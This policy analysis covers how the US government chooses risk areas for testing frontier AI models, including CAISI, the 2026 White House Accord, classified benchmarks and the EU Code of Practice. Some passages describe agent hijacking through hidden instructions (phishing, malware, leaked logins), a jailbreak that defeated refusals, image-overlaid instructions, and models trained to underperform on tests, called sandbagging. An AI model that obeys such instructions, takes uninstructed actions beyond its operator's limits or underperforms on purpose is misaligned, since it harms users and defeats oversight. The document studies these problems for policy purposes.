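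The last gap is that bank examiners have no power to make a developer retrain its model, even if they conclude that no identity check can keep up and that the developer should retrain it. They would have to ask CAISI, which would have to ask the developer.

Most of these obstacles are easy to remove. CAISI and each regulator could name a contact, agree in advance what a warning will contain, and set a limit of, say, ten working days for passing one on. The developers' agreements would need a sentence that permits sharing these warnings.

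### Shared tests, with additions for each sector

Critics of the sector approach say that regulators have neither access to the models nor people who can red-team them, and that a dozen agencies would run the same tests. Experience with cybersecurity rules supports the worry about duplication. According to GAO, the White House cyber director's view is that several sets of rules for one sector can lead to conflicting guidance and higher costs.

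One answer is to split the testing between CAISI and the sector regulators. CAISI would test each major model once for weaknesses that matter in every sector, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, leaking private data, inventing facts or misreporting its own actions. It would give every regulator the results, along with the exact model version and settings tested. Each regulator would then add the few tests that only its field needs, such as tests on drug doses for the FDA or on forged identities for the bank regulators.

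A shared core could greatly reduce the number of tests. If six regulators each need 20 tests and 14 of those are the same for all of them, separate programmes would run 120 tests per model. Running the 14 common tests once, plus six for each regulator, would take 50.

This arrangement would also ease the shortage of staff, because regulated firms would run and pay for the sector tests on their own products, as banks already do for their security controls. A regulator would need a few people who can tell a good test report from a bad one, rather than a large red team of its own.

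Core results can mislead, however, because the hospital or bank rarely uses the model exactly as CAISI tested it. It may have fine-tuned the model, connected it to other software or received an unannounced update from the vendor. Firms should therefore repeat a sample of the core tests on the finished product. If the model followed hidden instructions 2 per cent of the time in CAISI's tests and the hospital's version does so in 10 of 100 attempts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital needs to test its product in full.

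Developers may be harder to persuade. They cooperate with CAISI partly because it cannot punish them, and they might share less if they expected regulators to see every result. Regulators could promise to use core results only to supervise the firms in their own sectors. Most regulators have little power over developers anyway, so they would give up almost nothing by making this promise.

The larger problem is CAISI's testers' time. Running the shared core would take them away from biology and cyber unless Congress or the Commerce Department paid for more testers, and none of the sector regulators can judge that tradeoff. The FDA, for example, can say which medical errors are worst, but it has no way of knowing whether a month spent testing for them is worth more than a month of cyber testing on a simulated company network.

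## Who should choose the areas, and how much can be published

Sector regulators can't weigh harms in different fields against each other, so someone else in government has to. President Biden did this in Memorandum 25, but no public document has included such a comparison since President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House, the NSA, CAISI and the companies now each decide part of the question, and the Department of Energy may be deciding another part out of public view.

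Whoever chooses the risk areas should understand the harms, have little to gain from any particular choice, be able to get models tested, and have access to the relevant secrets. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

### The Accord leaves most of it to the companies

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults. An outside auditor then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee oversees the arrangement and receives reports from both. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

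On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), quoting the White House, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not a signatory.

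The timing is odd because the auditors could start a month before the standards they are meant to check companies against exist. The companies will also write those standards, because the Accord has them meet regularly to do so. A financial auditor works from accounting rules that the client did not write. Companies choose and pay financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to a regulator and can lose their licence.

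State law may eventually give AI auditors some of that backing. Crowell & Moring note that California enacted laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits by law. But because of antitrust law, a cautious company lawyer may not want executives agreeing with their rivals on which harms to test for. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

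A permanent industry body could also choose the areas. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, and it can fine or expel members because federal law requires most brokers to join. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked the chosen risk areas could leave.

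### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

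The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The White House established the group for 120 days, so unless Trump extends it, it will disband at about the time its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due. Nobody would then be responsible for keeping its list of risks up to date.

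At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- "model control and accountability".

This is the closest thing to a current federal list of core risk areas. It includes loss of control but not nuclear weapons, and it covers chemical weapons only if "dual-use applications" includes them. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the advisers will also look at "other concerns". But the Force named its three areas before the study began, so the advisers would have to make a special effort to recommend a fourth.

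Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, will lead the study (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever runs the tests. That worry is reasonable, and someone on the study should raise it, but a leader with no known position on how much testing is too much would be more reassuring.

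The Force can also put some pressure on companies. Michael will create a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late notification, but have not published a deadline. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against wrongdoing. The FTC can already act against deceptive claims, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised an outside audit and then skipped it, but not, on those grounds, against a company that never promised to test for biological risks.

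MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Kupor as saying that officials are not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to report on their own work. To check a company's claims independently, the government needs people who can test models, and most of those with experience of commercial models work for CAISI.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

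CAISI has had three leaders since April 2026. The White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his becoming director. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

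Around the time of the April dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

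On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* added that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. However, the story is consistent with the account in The Information, whose source was a current White House official.

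Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these jobs. Supporters reply that a small centre without a permanent director would gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Their argument has merit, because a warning about a dangerous model does little good if it is held up in the Commerce Department.

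The documented interference concerns who runs the centre and what it may publish. None of these accounts describes the White House changing a finding. But CAISI never had much formal protection, since its director can lose the job in a few days and no statute sets its duties. An informal reporting line also leaves few records, so if officials did soften a finding, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

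White House officials also keep changing. Cairncross lost his job in November because he lacked the credentials for it, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton is filling the post until the Senate considers a successor. This weakens one of the few checks in Executive Order 14409, which requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding that a model is over the cyber threshold. Clayton also leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

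### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

In June, administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Order 14409. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House also had CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

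That sentence is too broad. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which an AI agent misbehaves during training or testing. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI. On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, NIST released CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift.

The October guidance is useful for choosing risk areas because it gives loss of control a public federal definition. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page doesn't count, because someone instructed it. An agency could build a threat model on this definition without seeing anything classified.

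However, none of these documents is CAISI's own assessment of a particular model. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, did appear in July, after the reported halt. Officials may have exempted this kind of work because, since 2025, the centre's remit has included looking for vulnerabilities and backdoors in foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

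CAISI still publishes advice on testing, but it seems to have stopped publishing findings about American models. This makes it harder to judge whether the government has chosen the right areas. Congress can't learn from guidance on measuring uplift whether this year's models provide any.

The exemption for Kimi K3, if there was one, is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards, so a public report on its hacking skill could help an attacker more than the same report on a closed American model. The report also helps defenders, which may well justify publishing it, but that would also be a reason to publish more about American models.

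### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Legal power over developers | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Very strong in cyber, much less in biology | No stake in the companies, but it applies a threshold it helped to set | Can class a model as covered, but can't demand it | Full in its own field |
| CAISI | Measurement in several fields, with a small staff | No stake in the companies, but little protection from politicians | None | Through its partner agencies |
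| Super Intelligence Force | Can call on any agency; has announced no testers of its own | Led by political appointees | Only existing law, through the FTC and the Justice Department | Broad, through Clayton |
| Department of Energy | Unmatched in nuclear weapons; laboratories with wide skills | Career scientists under a political appointee | Little beyond the protection of nuclear secrets | Full for nuclear weapons |
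| Companies and auditors | Know the models best | Weakest, since the company pays the auditor | Complete control of their own products | Only what government shares |

The NSA and the Department of Energy look strong in this table, and either would be a good choice to run tests in its own field. Choosing between fields is a different job, because an agency full of cyber specialists will probably think cyber is important and can support that view with classified information that a biologist elsewhere can't check. The Department of Energy has the same problem with weapons. But it has a wider range of scientists, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make it a more serious candidate by giving its tests the force of law.

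The companies could tell the government much about what their models can do, but if they choose the areas, they also choose which of their own failures outsiders will look for. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or not use them at all. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies evaluate themselves and hire their own evaluators. One role is to test for harms that companies have little reason to look for.

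Only the White House can tell several departments to move people and money, and it showed in June that it could get a developer to restrict a model. But its priorities can change with the news or the staff. It also has an interest in good news about American companies, because the president has made American leadership in AI one of his main goals.

CAISI is the best placed to draft the list, mainly because it covers several fields and can ask specialists in other agencies for help, but it is the least able to impose one. It would be sensible for CAISI to publish a draft with its reasons, using classified advice from the NSA, Energy, Homeland Security and the health agencies, and for the White House then to approve or change it. Because the draft would be public, anyone could see if officials removed an area and ask why.

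For this to work, CAISI has to finish its draft before the White House edits it. If senior staff already report informally to the officials who will approve the list, those officials can remove an area before anyone outside sees it. Publishing the draft and giving the director a fixed term would do more to prevent this than moving a few offices back to the Commerce Department.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

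Officials have two good reasons for keeping the cyber benchmark and the framework around it out of public view.

Besides showing attackers what the government can't detect, publication could point them to the models just below the threshold, which would be nearly as capable as the covered ones but would not have been reviewed.

Developers that want to avoid a review could also train their models to score low on the tests. The training could make a model fail the kinds of task the developer expects to see but leave the underlying skill mostly intact. A customer or a thief might then recover that skill with a little fine-tuning.

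The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes, and AI tests contain many. OpenAI's July test included impossible tasks, and AISI's hardest cyber range had a configuration error, which readers can allow for because AISI disclosed it. There is no reason to think classified tests have fewer faults, and only a small group could notice them.

Even a test with no faults can misclassify a model. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 50. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 50 by luck, and its developer would face an unnecessary review. With 400 tasks and the same 50 per cent threshold, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. Outsiders could point out this problem without seeing any of the tasks, but they would need to know how many there are and how the agency treats borderline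 scores.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare. A company that doesn't know what the government considers dangerous can't test for it early in training, when changes are easiest to make. It may test more than it needs to, or simply wait for the review. Smaller developers are worse off than large ones, which can afford to send people to briefings.

Secrecy also weakens democratic accountability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain decisions of "immense public consequence". Those decisions can affect people who have never used a chatbot. This autumn, patches for flaws that AI had found caused a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, complain that the administration has been slow to explain the outages.

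The Associated Press compares AI testing unfavourably with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes what happened. The comparison works well for openness about methods, because carmakers know the crash test in advance and design for it, which mostly leads to safer cars. It works less well for publishing results, because criminals can use the knowledge of which AI model breaks into networks, while few can use the knowledge that a car crumples badly.

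### Independent assessors and published criteria

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made the most detailed proposal for fixing this. Both of its parts address Order 14409, and it would leave the benchmark classified.

The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside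 assessors examine cloud services for government use.

NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model. It would consult the NSA and CISA and base the criteria on what an organisation does. At present a hospital chain or a regional bank cannot find out whether it could qualify.

The Federation accepts that assessors would take time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That is probably right about facilities but less certain about time. If an assessor needed ten of the review's 30 days, the testers would lose a third of their time. The assessor would take up less of the review by checking each new version of the benchmark before any model arrives, and then looking only at borderline cases.

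The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to say that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place. A second assessor chosen by the Commerce Department or by Congress would help.

The department may not be keen either. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer and Trump's nominee for National Cyber Director, suspended a requirement for third-party assessments of defence contractors' cybersecurity and ordered a review of the programme. She may have had good reasons, and assessing AI models is different, but her decision suggests that the department would need convincing that another layer of assessors was worthwhile.

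The proposal also doesn't address the larger choice of which risk areas to cover. An assessor could tell the NSA that its cyber threshold is too high, but would not be asked whether the government should also have a biology threshold.

### Public areas and methods, classified questions and results

A middle course would be to publish the core risk areas, broad threat models and test methods, but classify the questions and results. Parts of the government already work this way. FedScoop described the subjects, size and construction of DualChem, while Scale keeps the questions private. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

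Publishing the areas would give attackers almost no help, because cyber, biological and chemical weapons have been on public federal lists for years and attackers already know that hacking is useful. Publishing the methods needs a little more care. An agency can say that it measures how many steps of a simulated intrusion a model completes, and how many attempts the model gets, without describing the network or the route through it.

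Private questions also make it harder to train to the test, and a small public practice set could help catch anyone who tries. Suppose the agency publishes 100 questions and keeps another 100 of the same difficulty private. A model answers 40 per cent of the public questions correctly and 60 per cent of the private ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the agency would have good reason to ask whether the developer had trained the model to fail the public questions. This only works if the two sets are equally hard, which the agency should first check on several older models.

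Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a private question had a wrong answer or a simulated network had a fault. People with clearances would have to check, and the Federation's assessors would be most useful for this. They could publish a short statement of how many questions they sampled and how many were defective. A defect rate of 2 per cent would be reassuring, while 20 per cent would be a reason to distrust the threshold.

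Classifying all results is the weakest part of the compromise. Developers should see their own results so they can fix the problems. The public could wait longer. A report that a model found a particular flaw in hospital software should stay secret until hospitals have had time to patch it, but after that there is much less reason for secrecy. The agency could publish a summary after, say, 90 days, giving the area, the number of attempts and how the model compared with earlier ones. It could delay a summary for longer if it gave the congressional intelligence committees a reason.

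Biology would need stricter publication rules, because a weakness there may be impossible to patch. But an agency could still report that it had tested a model for biological uplift, whether the result was above or below the previous generation's, and whether the developer had changed anything in response. Congress could then see if testers were spending months on an area where nothing was changing, and the report would reveal very little to a would-be attacker.

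## A fixed list or an open one

Once an agency has published its core risk areas, it has to decide how easily the list can change. With a short fixed list, testers can build up expertise over years, run the same tests on each new model and tell developers what to prepare for, but they won't test for harms that aren't on the list. An open list lets testers investigate whatever looks worrying, though their results are harder to compare from year to year.

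The federal government's lists have had drawbacks of both fixed and open lists. They have been short enough to miss some risks, and they have changed with nearly every new document, usually without a published reason.

### What $10 million a year can cover

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the British institute, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap: AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British budget as about £66 million a year, which is closer to the Associated Press's ratio.

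Suppose half of CAISI's money pays for testers who each cost $250,000 a year with overheads (both figures are invented). That would pay for 20 testers, or five for each of four core areas. If CAISI tried to cover loss of control and all twelve risks in NIST's AI 600-1, each would get one or two testers, and a single resignation could end a programme. A short list is hard to avoid at this size, but one badly chosen area would tie up a quarter of the testers.

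The House bill that would write CAISI into law would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI probably needs closer to $100 million. He had proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, agreed that CAISI could use more money, partly because the people it wants to hire can earn much more in industry.

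### Europe's four fixed risks and the search for others

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The part on severe risks covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that these companies must always assess:

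- CBRN attacks or accidents;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

None of the six federal documents compared earlier names manipulation.

Developers also have to look for other risks, in these steps:

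1. The developer lists candidates under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider serious incidents, near misses and what it has learned from monitoring its models after release.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. Other characteristics strengthen the case, such as harm that happens fast, is hard to reverse or needs only a few people to cause it.
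3. It writes scenarios for each risk that qualifies, as it does for the four fixed ones.
4. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code treats the four fixed risks more strictly in the last step. For each, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. For every risk, fixed or not, the Code also requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

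The search may exclude harms that older models could cause just as well, which probably rules out many of the everyday errors that sector regulators worry about. The developer also has little reason to search hard. As CSET explains, the developer must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable, so each extra risk is another possible obstacle to release.

A regulator could correct for this by doing its own search. But when the Code came out, the independent experts who chaired its drafting warned that the EU's AI Office was too busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the office's work. They asked for a foresight unit to do this.

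They also wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Developers have to reassess their own procedures at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities. The yearly cycle is a better model for a federal list, because the cyber time horizon would grow about 34-fold in two years if AISI's February trend continued.

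### How the British institute's areas changed

No law gives AISI a fixed list of risk areas, and it plans its own research, but ministers set its broad direction. The largest recent change came in February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI's research agenda that year also covered autonomous systems and the ways models influence people.

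The new team is a useful precedent for American agencies because it pairs technical testers with the department responsible for policing, which has expertise in abuse images that a testing centre lacks.

AISI's flexibility has probably helped it find vulnerabilities. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. AISI's much larger budget could also explain the difference, since a team with spare staff can follow up an odd result without abandoning its main work.

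### The tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, including for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence". On 30 September, CAISI published its first results, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises them.

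In the tests of agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' login details.

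The safeguard tests used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests worded this way, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI tested political content with 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party claims that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading. In December, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English.

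After that, political content disappeared from the published results.

| Models tested | Published | Cyber capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
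| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Cyber only | No |

The reports give no reason for the change. CAISI may have decided the question was settled, or run out of time, or kept testing without publishing.

CAISI was already working on agent hijacking, which it calls "a key area of focus", before the Action Plan. It had tested an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The Action Plan gave this work new targets, whereas the interest in party narratives came from the policy itself.

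### How far to trust those comparisons

The Commerce Department presented the DeepSeek results in a way that invites suspicion. Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and the report compared prices and downloads as well as security. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, a finding that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also reports. That is useful to a customer, but a price difference is not a danger that a red team needs to find.

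CAISI's later reports fit that message less well. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. These findings make it hard to argue that CAISI rigs its tests to favour American companies.

A more technical criticism is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. In the security and safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese model from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the closed American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers the companies use turned on. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a firm that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but less so for a customer of Z.ai's service. Refusals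 also matter less for an open-weight model, since users can remove them.

The political test's deeper problem is that it checks for only one government's claims. A model that repeated another government's propaganda, including the US government's, would not score badly. A better test would cover disputed claims by several governments and use graders from different countries who don't know which model wrote each answer.

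Even a fair version would be a weak candidate for a core risk area. A university could run it just as well as a federal agency, and little of it depends on classified information. The results could still help federal buyers, so CAISI could reasonably keep it as an inexpensive benchmark and assign its few specialists to other work.

### Risks that appear only in use

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, so it had long experience with problems that no list had predicted. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red teaming should not become benchmarking, because a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined. They start with the damage a product could do where people use it, then work backwards to how that damage might happen. The same language model poses much more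 risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction.

In one exercise, the team connected a language model to speech software and gave it advice on persuasion, and the resulting system could carry on a scam phone call by itself. In another, a model usually refused harmful instructions typed as text but often followed them when testers overlaid them on an image. The team also acts as ordinary users who run into failures without meaning any harm.

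The team found new ways to cause harms that were familiar long before these tests, such as fraud and illegal content. This suggests that much of the open-ended search can happen within areas already on a list. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that a small model may know too little about weapons to need a weapons assessment, so testers could skip some tests.

The paper describes a company's experience with its own products and does not count how many serious problems a fixed list would have missed. Most of the products were simpler than today's agents. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that an agency can find every important failure by testing a model on its own against a fixed list. CSET suggests releasing a model to a small group first, as software companies do with beta versions, so that red teamers can learn how people use it.

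### A rule for adding and retiring areas

A federal rule could combine a fixed core with a required search, as the Code does, and set out what evidence changes the core. Any one of these should be enough to start a pilot:

- **An incident.** An AI system harms someone, or nearly does, by a route that no current threat model covers. The 2026 agent break-ins would have qualified.
- **A jump in capability.** A model starts to pass a realistic test that earlier models always failed.
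- **A new threat model.** Someone inside or outside government submits a full account of a plausible harm, and a short test shows that a current model can do the most important step.

A pilot might last eight weeks. The agency would then score the harm on the same criteria as every other area and, if it wants to add the harm to the list, say which area will lose testers. Without that last requirement, additions would seem to take nothing from existing areas. The White House could also order a pilot, since elected officials are entitled to tell an agency what to look at, but the harm would still need a good score to stay after the pilot.

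Retiring an area should require stronger evidence, because rebuilding a team with security clearances takes much longer than disbanding one. An agency would have good grounds to retire an area if tests sensitive enough to detect meaningful uplift found none in two generations of models. The 2025 biology trial could not support such a decision because it had little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. An agency could also retire an area if another body can test it equally well, or if some other control has made model testing nearly pointless.

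An agency should not drop an area after a year without incidents, which is poor evidence about a rare, irreversible harm. It also should not drop an area because every model now passes the test. That is a reason to make the test harder. Retired areas would go on a public watch list and get a brief check every year.

Reserving a tenth of the testing budget for open-ended search is a reasonable starting point. In the invented 60-week budget from earlier, setting aside six weeks lowers the loss avoided in the named areas from 1.25 units to 1.20. The search would make up for that if it had about a one-in-eleven chance of finding, in time to act, a harm where testing could avert as much loss as it could in cyber. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since none of the six federal documents mentions agent hijacking, which CAISI now treats as a priority.

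The reserve should grow if Congress provides more money. In that example, the last week spent on a named area is worth about 70 per cent less with 120 weeks than with 60, so less is lost by spending that week on exploration instead.

CAISI would have to consult the agencies that hold the relevant secrets and any sector regulator whose firms would suffer the harm. It should also consult outside researchers, who have a smaller stake in existing programmes. Developers can say whether a test is practical, but they shouldn't have a veto. CAISI would publish the proposed change and the reasons for it before the White House decides, and send any classified reasons to the congressional intelligence committees.

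The agency would apply the whole rule once a year, and at once when a trigger occurs.

### Would the rule have dropped nuclear risk?

The two federal lists of 2026 left out nuclear and radiological risks, which had been on all the earlier lists. None of the public texts gives a reason.

No published test shows that newer models give less nuclear help than older ones. Another body could not take over the testing, because the correct answers are secret. There is no public sign that anyone consulted the Department of Energy about the omission, although its advice could be classified.

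The rule would therefore have kept nuclear weapons on the list, with the Department of Energy in charge. It would not have required a large budget, because uranium and plutonium are still too hard for most attackers to obtain.

Radiological weapons are a better candidate for removal, because a model can help so little with them. If a short check confirmed this for current models, the agency could move radiological weapons to the watch list and spend the time on something else.

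The government may have kept both areas in the classified annex to NSPM-11. If so, it could say publicly that the Department of Energy still tests models for nuclear risk and keep the details of the tests secret.
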